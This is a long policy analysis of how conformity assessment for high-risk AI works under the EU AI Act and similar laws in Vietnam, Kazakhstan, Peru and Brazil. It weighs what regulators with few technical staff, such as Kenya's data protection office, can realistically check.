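# Conformity assessment for high-risk AI where regulators have few technical staff

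## What conformity assessment is and what it asks of a regulator

Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. Examples include a laboratory dropping a crash helmet onto an anvil, an inspector walking through a food factory, and a toaster manufacturer's own engineer completing and signing a checklist. Governments rely on such procedures for goods whose safety buyers cannot judge for themselves, and in 2024 the European Union extended the method to artificial intelligence through its AI Act. The Act applies it to high-risk AI systems, the most strictly regulated category of permitted uses. Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, its provider (the party that develops or supplies it) must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

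Many middle-income countries (the World Bank's lower-middle and upper-middle income groups) are now writing similar laws. The bodies that will have to enforce them often employ few people who can examine an AI system. Whether the duties can work there depends on how much the state must do, which is easy to underestimate because providers do nearly all of the visible work.

### Who assesses, and who checks the assessor

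The toaster manufacturer's checklist is a self-assessment, or first-party assessment, because the provider examines its own product. In a third-party assessment, the examiner is independent of both the provider and the user. The examiner is often a certification body, which reviews evidence and certifies that the product meets the requirements. The EU authorises some of these bodies, called notified bodies, to carry out the assessments its laws require.

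Certification bodies certify products or firms. Accreditation, one level higher, is formal confirmation that a certification body or laboratory is competent to do its work. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes how the EU arranges this. Each member state has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority, which assesses certifiers and laboratories against international standards. There are separate standards for testing laboratories, inspection bodies, certifiers of management systems and certifiers of products. Jacobs and colleagues work at the German accreditation body, so they know the system first-hand, and their account shows how many layers of trained people a single certificate depends on.

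When a product is examined matters as much as who examines it. An assessment before sale covers a design, documents and perhaps a test. In market surveillance, public authorities check products already on sale or in use. European product law depends on both. A manufacturer can put the CE mark on many ordinary goods based on its own assessment, and Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), calls the mark a "key indicator (but not a test)" of conformity. Inspectors test these goods only once they are on sale, if at all.

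Self-assessment saves public money before products go on sale, but it is not cheap for the state overall because the authorities must find the bad products later. Third-party assessment moves the technical work to certifiers, but someone must then supervise them.

### The EU procedure, followed through with one bank

Most comparable laws, including Vietnam's, take at least part of their outline from the EU AI Act. Suppose a European bank builds a model that calculates a credit score from an applicant's income, debts and repayment history, and the bank lends to people who score above a cut-off. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system. It is also the provider, because the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, cover an organisation that develops a system for its own use under its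 own name. At every step, the bank does some of the work and the state must do the rest. The state's share requires five different skills: reading a file, judging a test, repeating a test, supervising a certifier and ordering a withdrawal.

The bank starts by classifying its model. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that already needs third-party assessment, such as a lift or a medical device, or because it helps keep such a product safe. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III of the Act, which lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Credit scoring falls under essential services. The law firm William Fry says the Commission's guidelines put it there whatever else the software does, though McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* notes an exception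 for fraud detection.

The bank classifies its own system, based on an "intended purpose" that it also wrote. The Act also exempts Annex III systems that do not materially influence a decision. A bank might argue that its score only prepares the file for a loan officer. If the officer follows the score nearly every time, the argument is wrong, but the paperwork may not show this. A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasoning and register the system, and the authorities may ask to see the reasoning. Reviewing that file takes legal skill and some knowledge of how loan officers behave, but hardly any computer science.

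Next comes the technical documentation. Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou (2025), in *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act*, list the seven requirements that a high-risk system has to meet:

- a risk management system
- governance of the data used for training and testing
- the technical documentation itself
- automatic record-keeping
- information for deployers
- human oversight
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

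For the bank, this means documenting where the loan histories came from, how often the model errs, what it logs and how staff can overrule it. The bank also needs a quality management system, the set of internal procedures it uses to control development.

An official can quickly check whether the file has a chapter on accuracy. Judging a test, the second skill, means deciding whether the accuracy figure is meaningful, and it takes a statistician or someone with similar skills. A well-known problem with credit data is that a bank learns who repays only among the people it lent to, so a test on past borrowers can show high accuracy and still be nearly worthless for the kind of applicant the bank used to reject. An official who has never encountered this problem will not notice it in a tidy report.

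The bank then turns to Article 43, which determines who carries out the assessment. One of the two main routes is internal control, set out in Annex VI, in which the provider makes three checks. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that the development process and the plan for later monitoring match the documentation. According to AESIA, once the provider has made these checks, the assessment counts as carried out and passed. The provider must keep a full record of the assessment, which the authorities see only if they ask for it.

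Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the provider's quality system and documentation, and it can have full access to the training and test data. It may demand further evidence or tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate ones itself. If none of this settles the matter, it can ask for the trained model and its parameters. It then issues a certificate or refuses with reasons. If the problem is the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the notified body carries out periodic audits, with access to the premises where the developers work.

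For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including the one that covers the bank in our example, providers must use internal control, so most Annex III systems are self-assessed. The exception is biometrics, where a provider may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body if it has fully applied either harmonised standards (official technical specifications that carry a presumption of compliance) or the Commission's substitute for them. The harmonised standards are late, and if neither they nor the substitute exists, the provider must use a notified body. AI inside regulated products follows the procedure in the product's own law.

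Repeating a test, the third skill, thus belongs mostly to notified bodies. It needs engineers, computing power and suitable data. But when police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that must take the Annex VII route, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. A country that copied this rule word for word would commit its own officials to the full technical examination of some of the most sensitive systems.

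The fourth skill, supervising a certifier, falls to what the Act calls a notifying authority, which designates and monitors notified bodies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets up a list of codes for the kinds of system that a body may assess, with separate entries for remote biometric identification and emotion recognition, and for technologies such as text, images and structured data. The authority has to decide whether an applicant is competent for each code it requests. Its officials must be able to judge whether an applicant can test a face recognition system, for example, even if they can't test one themselves.

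The EU's choice of self-assessment for the other seven areas was probably a judgement about both risk and manpower. Article 43 allows the Commission to move those areas to the notified-body route. In deciding whether to do so, the Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have "adequate capacities and resources".

Jacobs and colleagues identify a further problem with how the Act covers AI inside products. The Act takes both the risk classes and the assessment procedures for this AI from older product-safety laws, which were not written with AI in mind. If the older law does not require third-party assessment, the AI component is not high-risk, however much danger it adds. Some of the borrowed procedures also omit audits of the quality system. An importing country may not have the older laws at all, and a reference to a lift directive does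 little where there is neither an equivalent directive nor a lift inspectorate.

After completing its assessment, the bank signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. The state then has little to do except read a very short file and check that it is signed. The declaration is still useful because it establishes who is responsible for the system if the declaration turns out to be false.

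The bank then registers the model in an EU database. The state can learn from the entry that the system exists and who is behind it, but registration involves no judgement that the system is safe. The Omnibus shortened the form for providers who claim the exemption for Annex III systems but kept the duty to register, because, according to the European Union, these entries remain "crucial for effective market surveillance". They serve that purpose only if someone compares the list with the market and asks, for example, why three of the country's ten largest lenders are not on it. A clerk who knows the banking sector can do this.

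Before using a system, some deployers must also write an impact assessment, which analyses the system's likely harms and the measures against them. The Omnibus lets them fill parts of it with cross-references to an assessment they have already made under data protection law. It also calls for a questionnaire template and an automated tool to help fill it in. These changes will save honest firms much duplicated work, but they will also make an empty assessment quicker to produce.

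Under Article 72, as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, the bank must monitor the model once it is running, and may build this monitoring into the internal governance that financial law already requires. If the bank changes the model substantially, it must assess it again. But if a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the outset do not count as substantial and need no new assessment. The model used to decide loans in the third year may therefore have little in common with the one originally assessed, and only someone who requests a new test and can judge it will notice.

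A bank's market surveillance authority is normally its financial supervisor. The European Commission's *Article 74* page, part of its online edition of the Act, sets out the authority's right to full access to documentation and data sets, remotely if necessary. To get source code, the authority must show that it needs the code and that tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents "have been exhausted or proved insufficient". An authority without staff who can run those tests will struggle to show that it has exhausted them, so in practice only a regulator that already has technical staff can use the article's strongest power.

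The last task is to order a withdrawal. Under Article 79, as reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, an authority that finds a system does not comply must require correction, withdrawal from the market or recall. Recall can mean disabling a system that is already in use, in which case our bank would have to go back to its loan officers or its previous scorecard. This task takes legal and administrative skill. An engineer can supply the finding, but it has to survive an appeal, and the authority also needs a director willing to stop a large bank from using a tool that makes it money.

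### A procedure that has not yet run

No European bank has yet had to do any of this. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, expects the extra time to do little to reduce the work.

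Systems already in use before those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. A bank that starts using a model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to assess it.

The European Union attributed the delay mainly to late standards and to national enforcement authorities that were also late. Two years after the law entered into force, some of the world's richest states, with decades of experience in product regulation, did not have their enforcement bodies ready. This should worry anyone who plans to run the same procedure with a fraction of the staff. Because of the delay, the most copied model in the field also has no enforcement record for high-risk AI. Evidence on how such duties work has to come from regulators who have enforced similar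 ones for years in data protection, medical devices and telecoms.

### Three questions for every instrument

A law can impose all of the duties above and leave everything as it was. A paper exercise is a duty that firms meet by filing documents which affect neither the system nor the regulator's decisions. Three questions help to tell a paper exercise from real oversight, and they apply equally to a register, a certificate or a fine:

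1. Does the regulator learn something it did not know?
2. Can the regulator detect a false or empty filing?
3. Does detection change the system in use?

An invented case shows how a fully documented system can fail all three. A lender in a middle-income country serves salaried workers and a growing number of market traders, who have no payslips. By law, it must register its scoring model and send a documentation file to a small ministry office. The lender tests the model on 10,000 past borrowers, all of whom repaid: 9,500 salaried workers and 500 traders. The model would have refused 4% of the salaried workers (380 people) and 30% of the traders (150 people). With 530 wrong refusals in total, the lender reports an error rate of 5.3%, under its own limit of 6%. The file also has a chapter on human oversight, a risk register and a complete test log. On the registration form, the lender ticks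 a box to confirm that the test data represent the people the model will score.

Half of the lender's new applicants are traders, and with that mix of applicants the model rejects 17 of every 100 people who would have repaid.

The office has learned little. It already knew that the lender scores applicants by computer, because the lender advertises this, and the 5.3% figure describes a population quite unlike the one now applying for loans. The office can't detect the problem, because every chapter is present and the arithmetic is right. The only false statement is a ticked box, which may have been ticked in good faith. To catch it, an official would have to ask for the error rate in each group or compare the test sample with current applications, and nobody in the office knows to do either.

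Some months later a newspaper reports that traders with spotless records cannot get loans, which is how the office detects the problem. The law allows the office to demand a complete file but not to suspend a model, so it writes to the lender. The lender sends a new version of the file with the results broken down by group. The office marks the entry as updated, but the model still rejects traders with spotless records.

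A duty to document can do good even if no official ever opens the file, because the lender's own analyst may notice the 30% while writing up the test and take it to a manager. This surely happens, and it is the best argument for self-assessment where the state is weak. But it works only in a firm that cares about the result or thinks somebody may one day ask for it. A firm that cares might well have run the breakdown without a statute, and other firms will take the duty seriously only if the regulator is known to ask for the results.

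## AI laws in middle-income countries and who must enforce them

Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Peru have AI rules in force. Brazil's Senate has passed a bill, and Kenya and Nigeria are drafting rules. Vietnam has come closest to adopting the whole European procedure, and it did so quickly. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the Ministry of Science and Technology put a draft out for comment on 29 September 2025 and closed the consultation three weeks later. The bill reached the National Assembly on 27 November, passed on 10 December and took effect on 1 March 2026.

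According to JURIST's *Vietnam implements sweeping AI law*, Vietnam's law largely mirrors the EU's AI Act. The EU postponed duties under its Act, but Vietnam let its law take effect and supplied the missing parts later, at least one of them after a deadline that depended on it.

### What a Vietnamese provider files

Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* sorts AI systems into three risk levels. High-risk systems could do significant damage to life, health, rights or national interests. Medium-risk systems could mislead people who do not realise they are dealing with a machine. All other systems are low-risk. The provider classifies its own system before putting it into use, and may ask the ministry for guidance if it cannot tell which level applies. Decree 142, which implements the law and has been in force since 1 May 2026, makes the provider legally responsible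 for an accurate and truthful classification (quoted in Nam Dương, *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*).

Providers of low-risk systems do not have to file anything. According to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), other providers prepare a dossier that describes the system, its purpose, where it will run, whom it affects, the main input data and the measures against risk. They generally do not have to submit source code, model parameters or raw training data. They then notify the ministry of the system's classification through a national online portal, which automatically issues an identification code and an electronic confirmation.

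An automatically issued code shows only that a form was submitted. If the lender with the 5.3% error rate had to notify the ministry of its model, it would get its code as quickly as a lender whose tests were sound. The ministry would learn much the same about both lenders, though it would at least know whom to contact about a complaint.

Decree 142 also lets a provider use its data protection impact assessment in place of the AI dossier, or as part of it. But that assessment covers which personal data a firm handles and how it protects people's rights in them. Even a thorough one can omit how often the model is wrong about market traders.

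Many Vietnamese products will also run on another company's model. Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam* notes that the duty to classify does not apply to foundation models, the large general models on which other firms build. It does apply to a start-up that pays for access to one and builds a tutoring service on it. The decree requires the start-up to provide only information within its lawful access and control, which is fair because it can't hand over what it doesn't have. As a result, an honest dossier may contain almost nothing about the model that produces the answers.

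### Conformity assessment without a published method

A high-risk system also needs a conformity assessment before use, and another after any significant change. VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) lists four steps. The provider classifies the system and prepares the technical documentation. It then does the assessment or has an assessment body do it, publishes the result on the portal, and monitors risks once the system is running.

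The assessment must confirm that the system meets Article 14 of the law, which covers risk management, data quality, documentation and logs, human supervision, transparency and incident handling. These requirements closely resemble the EU's seven, but none matches the EU's requirement on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The law's general principles mention safety, and technical standards may add an accuracy test later. Under the statute alone, however, an assessor could pass a model with a high error rate if the provider had documented the risk and a human could step in.

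In Vietnam, the Prime Minister decides which AI systems need a certificate from an outside body. The Prime Minister's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) names 46 systems and specifies the conformity assessment route for each. Providers may assess most of these systems themselves. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), only listed systems carry the high-risk duties.

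In May 2026 VCI Legal could not tell which organisations were licensed to carry out the outside assessments. The law requires these organisations to be independent and technically competent, and it requires the state to supervise them periodically, as the EU's notifying authorities do with notified bodies.

It is also unclear how systems should be assessed. A February 2026 draft of the decree, summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines concerning performance monitoring requirements in Decree No. 2026/ND-CP*, provided for technical testing and an examination of the dossier. On 5 June, Tilleke & Gibbins reported that the government had still not issued guidance on assessment methods. The firm's July note on the list and Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors*, written in August 2026, both explain who may assess each system, but neither mentions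 a method or guidance for doing it. The methods may still be missing.

Their absence matters most for self-assessment. For example, the list includes systems that mark school examinations. One provider might compare its system's marks with those of two teachers on 200 essays from a single school in Hanoi. Another might use several thousand essays from every region and look separately at pupils whose first language is not Vietnamese. Both could report a successful assessment, and an official who thought the first test inadequate would have no published standard to cite. Hoàng and Nguyễn (2026) compared Vietnam's rules with the EU's conformity assessment in a journal article published two weeks after the law took effect, and also found gaps in the domestic framework.

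### The portal and the deadlines

The ministry opened the portal on 28 August 2026, according to *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026) in the government's online newspaper, Báo Điện tử Chính phủ. The portal accepts risk classifications, system registrations, applications for supervised trials, reports of serious incidents and periodic reports. It also publishes assessment results and the outcomes of violation cases.

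The portal opened two months after the deadline for some firms to use it. Viet An Law reports that organisations with systems already running before March had to submit a notice on the portal, with a plan for complying, before 30 June. On 5 June, Tilleke & Gibbins found that there was no portal yet and that nobody had announced a formal alternative. It would be hard to penalise firms for missing the deadline, and a regulator that begins by overlooking late filings for good reasons may find it harder to be strict later.

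The portal also connects firms with support programmes, computing infrastructure and shared data. This support may encourage more firms to register than any threat of punishment would, because a start-up that wants subsidised computing has a reason to register under its real name. But the firms with the most to hide probably don't apply for such support.

Vietnam's law requires a conformity assessment before a listed system is used, but Decision 33 gives providers more time. Listed systems that were in operation before 15 August 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 if they are in healthcare, education or finance. Systems that start within six months after 15 August also have until 1 March 2027, so a provider that launches a listed system in December 2026 can run it for nearly three months before the assessment is due. The authorities can stop a system sooner if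 they find a risk of serious damage. No listed system has yet reached its deadline, and Vietnam, like the EU, has no enforcement record for high-risk AI.

### Incident reports

The duty to report incidents applies to every AI system, whatever its risk level. Serious incidents include deaths, grave harm to health, major property damage, serious infringements of rights and severe disruption of essential services. The provider must send a preliminary report within 72 hours if the incident is an emergency or the system is out of control, and within five working days otherwise. If nobody can reach the provider, the deployer must report. A full report is due within 15 days. These deadlines are looser than those in the draft decree, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026).

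The reporting period starts when the firm confirms the incident. Viet An Law adds that a firm must confirm as soon as it has enough initial information, without waiting for a complete investigation, and that a report does not count as an admission of fault. These are sensible rules for a regulator with few engineers. Officials learn something new from a report that a surgical robot has injured a patient, and they can understand it without computing skills. The law then lets them request suspension, recall or a new assessment.

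Incident reports work badly for harm that builds up without a distinct event. If a lender's model rejects many reliable traders, no single refusal looks serious, and the firm never reaches a point where it would "confirm" an incident. The traders don't know why they were refused. The pattern appears only when someone adds up the refusals by occupation, which the lender is best placed to do.

### Who reads the files in Vietnam

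Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology leads AI governance nationally, other ministries set requirements for AI in their own sectors, and provincial People's Committees govern AI locally. The science ministry includes an Authority for Digital Technology and AI, whose director spoke at the August briefing where the ministry launched the portal. VietNamNet's *Vietnam targets top three ASEAN ranking in AI by 2030*, which covers the briefing, gives national targets for 2030 that include 10,000 highly qualified AI professionals and 500,000 workers trained to operate AI. It gives no figure for the staff who will read submissions to the portal, and the law sets no minimum number.

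The law gives officials a large workload. They must inspect high-risk systems periodically and when there are signs of a violation, though the law does not say how often the periodic inspections must happen. They must also supervise medium-risk systems through reports, sample tests or outside assessments. Someone has to verify incident reports and supervise the assessment bodies. Supervised trials, known as sandboxes, also need officials. According to Viet An Law, provincial committees confirm trials in the two lower tiers that stay within one province, ministries confirm those that cross provinces, and the Ministry of Public Security handles the most sensitive tier.

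Under Article 21 of the law, the authorities may also use sandbox trial results as a basis for recognising conformity assessment results or reducing a provider's duties. If a province with no AI specialists supervises the trial, the quality of a later national decision may depend on what its officials noticed.

The powers of inspection look adequate. A provider does not have to disclose source code, detailed algorithms or parameters when it explains its system, but during an inspection it must supply technical dossiers, logs and training data. These would be enough to catch our lender if the inspector thought to count refusals by occupation. According to Viet An Law, the authorities may also require an independent assessment of a high-risk system. Once licensed assessors exist, an official who suspects a problem but can't run the test could send the system to one of them.

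Some of the most important deployers will be other parts of the state. The national strategy aims for data and AI to support 60% of administrative decisions by 2030. Public agencies that operate high-risk systems, or systems with a significant effect on rights or the public interest, must write an impact assessment. The agency is responsible for the report's honesty and completeness, and publishes it without secrets or personal data. Publication at least lets journalists and affected citizens check it for false claims. But an official at the science ministry who finds one would have to ask another ministry to switch off a system that it had probably announced as a success.

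### Penalties in Vietnam

If inspectors find a dishonest declaration, the authorities can demand a new classification, ask for more documents or suspend use of the system. These powers matter more than fines because only suspension reliably stops the harm.

The law left administrative fines to the Government. Decree 142 has no schedule of fines, according to *Decree 142/2026/NĐ-CP AI Law Compliance*, a page by AesirX, which sells compliance software. A provider therefore cannot look up the fine for noncompliance in the decree, even though it created most of the paperwork. Other Vietnamese laws may penalize particular conduct.

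Liability for damage may prove more effective. If a high-risk system causes damage, the deployer must compensate the victim even when everyone followed the rules, unless the victim intentionally caused the damage or, in general, in cases of force majeure. The deployer can recover the money from the provider only if the two have agreed on this. A hospital buying a surgical robot therefore has a strong reason to ask for test results and a good contract before it signs, so some checking happens without any work by the ministry. Liability helps less where victims can't tell that a machine harmed them, and a small hospital may be no better than the ministry at reading a test report.

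### Kazakhstan, Peru and Brazil

Kazakhstan's president signed an AI law in November 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It bans certain uses, sorts other systems by risk and requires labels on synthetic content. The lead body is the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, which the government created in September 2025. Like Vietnam's science ministry, it must both promote the use of AI across the economy and restrain it. The few officials who understand the technology are likely to work in such a ministry, which is a practical advantage, but they will be reluctant to suspend a product that counts towards their own targets.

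Peru passed a short framework law in 2023 and followed it with a detailed regulation in September 2025. The regulation bans some uses, defines high-risk ones and phases in its duties sector by sector over several years. The Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, in the prime minister's office, supervises compliance and also runs the state's digital services. The phasing suits a small office because it can learn from one sector before taking on the next.

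Brazil has the most ambitious proposal of the three. Its Senate passed bill PL 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which can still change it. The Senate's text would require an algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems, with fines of up to 50 million reais per violation. The data protection agency would coordinate enforcement, while existing regulators would keep responsibility for their own sectors. The central bank, which already employs people who understand credit risk, would therefore oversee a bank's scoring model. A sector with no strong regulator, such as recruitment, would depend much more on the coordinating agency.

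### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Many jurisdictions give responsibility for AI to existing bodies. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined rules on general-purpose AI, or models that can perform many tasks. They chose jurisdictions, including the EU, that matter to how these models are used or regulated but host no frontier developer. They coded each provision in the primary texts separately, so that a long strategy document would not count the same as a statute. The provisions fall into four areas: assessment of systemic risks, evaluation and verification, prohibitions, and reporting of serious incidents. They also recorded confirmed absences of rules as data. The figures are as of 30 July 2026.

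Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of all provisions are in binding law. Eleven jurisdictions have provisions in every area, though six of those have only one provision in at least one area. Four in five of the responsible bodies have mandates that predate general-purpose AI. They mostly regulate other fields and receive reports through channels built for those fields. Almost every evaluation body in the sample lacks the power to act on its findings.

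An evaluation body without enforcement powers can satisfy the first two of the three questions and still fail the third. It may test a model, find it dangerous and expose a developer's false claim, but the model stays in use unless another authority acts on the finding. In Vietnam, by contrast, the ministry can suspend a system, but it is unclear whether it has the staff to identify which systems should be suspended.

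The mapping supports only part of the case about middle-income countries. The sample includes rich jurisdictions, so the low share of binding rules is not unique to poor administrations. The mapping also covers general-purpose models, whereas most duties in Vietnam's law apply to particular uses, such as marking examinations or approving loans. A country with no binding rule for model developers could still have a strict one for banks. Schwab and colleagues did not set out to measure staffing or enforcement, and their paper is a working draft.

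The African laws in the mapping are still drafts. According to Schwab and colleagues, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for providers in the sample. Lawmakers can still work out how many people will read the filings, which is much easier to settle before a law passes than after.

Regulators in middle-income countries should not rely on Europe to check AI documentation for them. Schwab and colleagues relay an argument that AI firms can easily keep two standards of paperwork. Privacy law made companies rebuild their data systems, and it was then simplest to use the new ones everywhere. An AI provider, by contrast, can sell the same trained model in every market, with full documentation for European customers and the legal minimum for others. There is a counterargument for the largest general-purpose models, because some European safety measures change the model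 itself, and customising it for each country would cost too much. The maker of a credit-scoring product, however, could provide much less documentation in Nairobi than in Frankfurt, and the regulator in Nairobi would have to know what to ask for.

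## What a small technical staff can and cannot check

Kenya already has a regulator that does much of what an AI law would require. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, which opened in November 2020, registers organisations that handle personal data, reviews their impact assessments and inspects some of them. In 2023 it showed that it could act against a well-known company by suspending Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises to give them a digital identity. The office's record gives a fair idea of how much a moderately sized regulator can check.

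### Five things that people call capacity

A regulator that "lacks capacity" may be short of any of five things:

- headcount, the number of people in post
- technical skill, the ability of those people to examine a system or judge someone else's test of it
- legal power to obtain data and access, with a penalty for refusal
- independence from the firms and ministries it oversees
- money to hire outside experts

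A regulator can have a legal mandate or funding and still lack skilled staff. Lesotho has had a data protection law since 2011, but nobody has appointed the commission that should enforce it, according to Cenfri's *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa* (2026). South Africa's regulator is one of the best resourced on the continent, yet it reports that it cannot keep skilled staff. Even if it filled every vacancy, it might still have nobody who can examine a model.

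Argentina's data protection authority had experienced specialists but weak powers. Its law of 2000 set a maximum fine of 100,000 pesos, then worth US$100,000. By 2022 inflation had reduced this to barely US$500, a former head of the authority recalls in the foreword to Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson's *Understanding the Challenges Data Protection Regulators Face*. A fine that small gives a firm little reason to comply with a demand for documents. Until a reform in 2017, the justice minister could also dismiss the authority's director like any other employee.

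Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson drew on a 2021 roundtable of African and Latin American regulators and on later interviews. One African regulator described starting out with four colleagues, no staff and no money for consultants. In another African country, an activist said the authority sat inside a ministry under the presidency, although the government was the country's biggest processor of data. Ten more engineers would not help that authority much, because it would still be part of the government it has to check.

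Kenya's data protection office is large by regional standards. Kenya's Auditor-General found that two employees with disabilities made up about 2% of the office's workforce, which implies a staff of around 100. The median African data protection authority had 14 staff in 2018. Two of the Kenyan office's three deputy commissioners hold a professional certificate in auditing information systems. This qualification is useful, but auditing information systems is different from testing a machine-learning model.

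### One inspection every 150 years

According to its annual report for 2024/25, published in the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*, the office registered 6,965 organisations and carried out 46 audits or inspections that year. The number of audits or inspections was 0.66% of the number of registrations, so at that pace an average registrant would be audited or inspected about once every 150 years.

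A table in the report appears to give 45 inspections, but its breakdown of 31 public bodies and 15 private ones adds up to 46. It also lists 50 "assessments" of data handlers without explaining what they involved. If these were inspections too, the interval between inspections would fall to about 73 years.

The office issued 6,965 certificates in a single year, against a target of 10,000. That figure cannot also be the running total since 2020, as the fee income helps to show. The office collected about KSh 55.9 million in registration fees that year, or roughly KSh 8,000 per certificate, which fits the range of KSh 4,000 to 16,000 in Business Today's *Businesses rushing to register as data controllers, processors*. If the 6,965 certificates had been issued over five years, that year's average fee would have been far above this range.

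A certificate lasts 24 months, so many from the previous year were still valid. Fee income in that year was about KSh 34.3 million, or about 4,300 certificates at the same average fee. The office may therefore have had around 11,000 current registrants, which would put more than 240 years between visits to each one. This estimate is rough, but it leaves out organisations that never registered and those that Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (Registration of Data Controllers and Data Processors) Regulations* exempt, so the simpler figure of 150 years is, if anything, too low.

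Kenya's Data Protection Act caps an administrative fine at KSh 5 million (about US$39,000 in 2025), or at 1% of the firm's annual turnover if that is lower. A 0.66% chance of paying KSh 5 million has an expected cost of about KSh 33,000 a year, so a firm would not spend more than that on avoiding the fine if the fine were its only concern.

Suppose a proper test of a credit-scoring model costs KSh 1 million. For the test to pay for itself, the yearly chance of the maximum fine would have to reach 20%. The office would then have to make about 1,400 inspections a year instead of 46, which no plausible round of hiring would make possible.

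The expected fine is the chance of a visit multiplied by the chance that the inspector notices the fault and by the size of the fine. The KSh 33,000 estimate generously assumes that the inspector always notices the fault and that the fine is the legal maximum. If an inspector would notice the problem at the lender described earlier, whose tidy file concealed that its model refused 30% of reliable market traders, only one time in five, the expected fine falls to KSh 6,600. Technical skill makes inspectors more likely to notice faults, but it doesn't make visits more likely unless it also makes inspections quicker.

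The calculation also assumes that inspections are random and are the only risk a firm faces. An office that picks its targets well can make inspection much more likely for the firms that matter. Firms also fear complaints, orders to stop, compensation claims and bad press. In Kenya, complaints are far more common than inspections. The office received 2,071 complaints in 2024/25 and reports that it investigated and resolved 1,988. allAfrica's *ODPC Issues 184 Compensation Orders to Data Protection Complainants* (2026) reports 184 compensation orders out of 9,061 complaints since the law was passed in 2019.

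The amount the office collected in fines is a better guide to the risk of a fine than the number of notices it issued. Its report gives 53 enforcement notices and seven penalty notices in one place, and 16 and 20 in another. The Auditor-General's opinion does not settle which is right, because it covers only the financial statements. Those statements show KSh 754,454 in fines and penalties for the year, or about KSh 108 for each certificate issued. Some penalties may still have been unpaid or under appeal, but the average registrant paid about 74 times the KSh 108 for its certificate.

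### Does oversight need engineers?

Figures like these often lead people to conclude that without technical staff there can be no oversight. The argument has four premises:

1. A regulator oversees AI systems only if it can find out when one breaks the rules.
2. Finding out requires a technical examination of the system.
3. Only people with technical training can do such an examination.
4. Those people must work for the regulator.

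Some rules concern whether anyone should use a system at all, and a regulator applying them may not need to look for hidden defects. In 2023, Senegal's data protection commission rejected a company's application to monitor its employees with facial recognition, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The commission objected to the use itself because of the privacy risks. A lawyer can make that decision without knowing how often the software mistakes one employee for another.

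The second premise fails in some important cases. Police in Buenos Aires could lawfully use the city's facial recognition system only to look for people on a list of fugitives. Court-ordered examiners found that it had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026, *Open Veins of AI Auditing*), and a judge declared its use unconstitutional. Getting the search records took a lawsuit, but comparing them with the list does not require advanced computer science.

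Other faults can only be found with statistics. Eticas, the auditing organisation behind *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, examined a model that a Latin American government used to score 3.9 million children on their risk of entering a protection programme that separated them from their families. Its advertised score of 0.94 means that if you pick one child who was later separated and one who was not, the model ranks the first as riskier 94% of the time. This is easily mistaken for 94% accuracy. At the threshold that triggered alerts, the model missed about one in four of the children who were separated.

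Most of the system's alerts were also false alarms. About three children in 1,000 were separated, and the system raised alerts for the riskiest 5%, or 50 in 1,000. If it caught 73% of the three, about two of those 50 alerts concerned a child who would be separated. An official who knows some statistics could work this out from the file in ten minutes, but an official who doesn't would probably have accepted the 0.94. Complaints would not have helped either, because a child whom the system overlooks doesn't know the system exists.

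So the third premise is right about faults like these, but finding them often takes only modest training. Eticas also used 2,874 records from one hospital to audit Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be getting worse. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 68% of the alerts for men were correct but only 39% of those for women, a comparison that anyone with the records and a spreadsheet can make.

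A small office can't run a broad evaluation of every new large language model. Dias's *Closing the AI Assurance Divide* reports that one such academic evaluation of 30 models cost about US$38,000 in access fees and used some 19,500 hours of specialised computing. A small office could still test what a particular tutoring service tells a sample of pupils.

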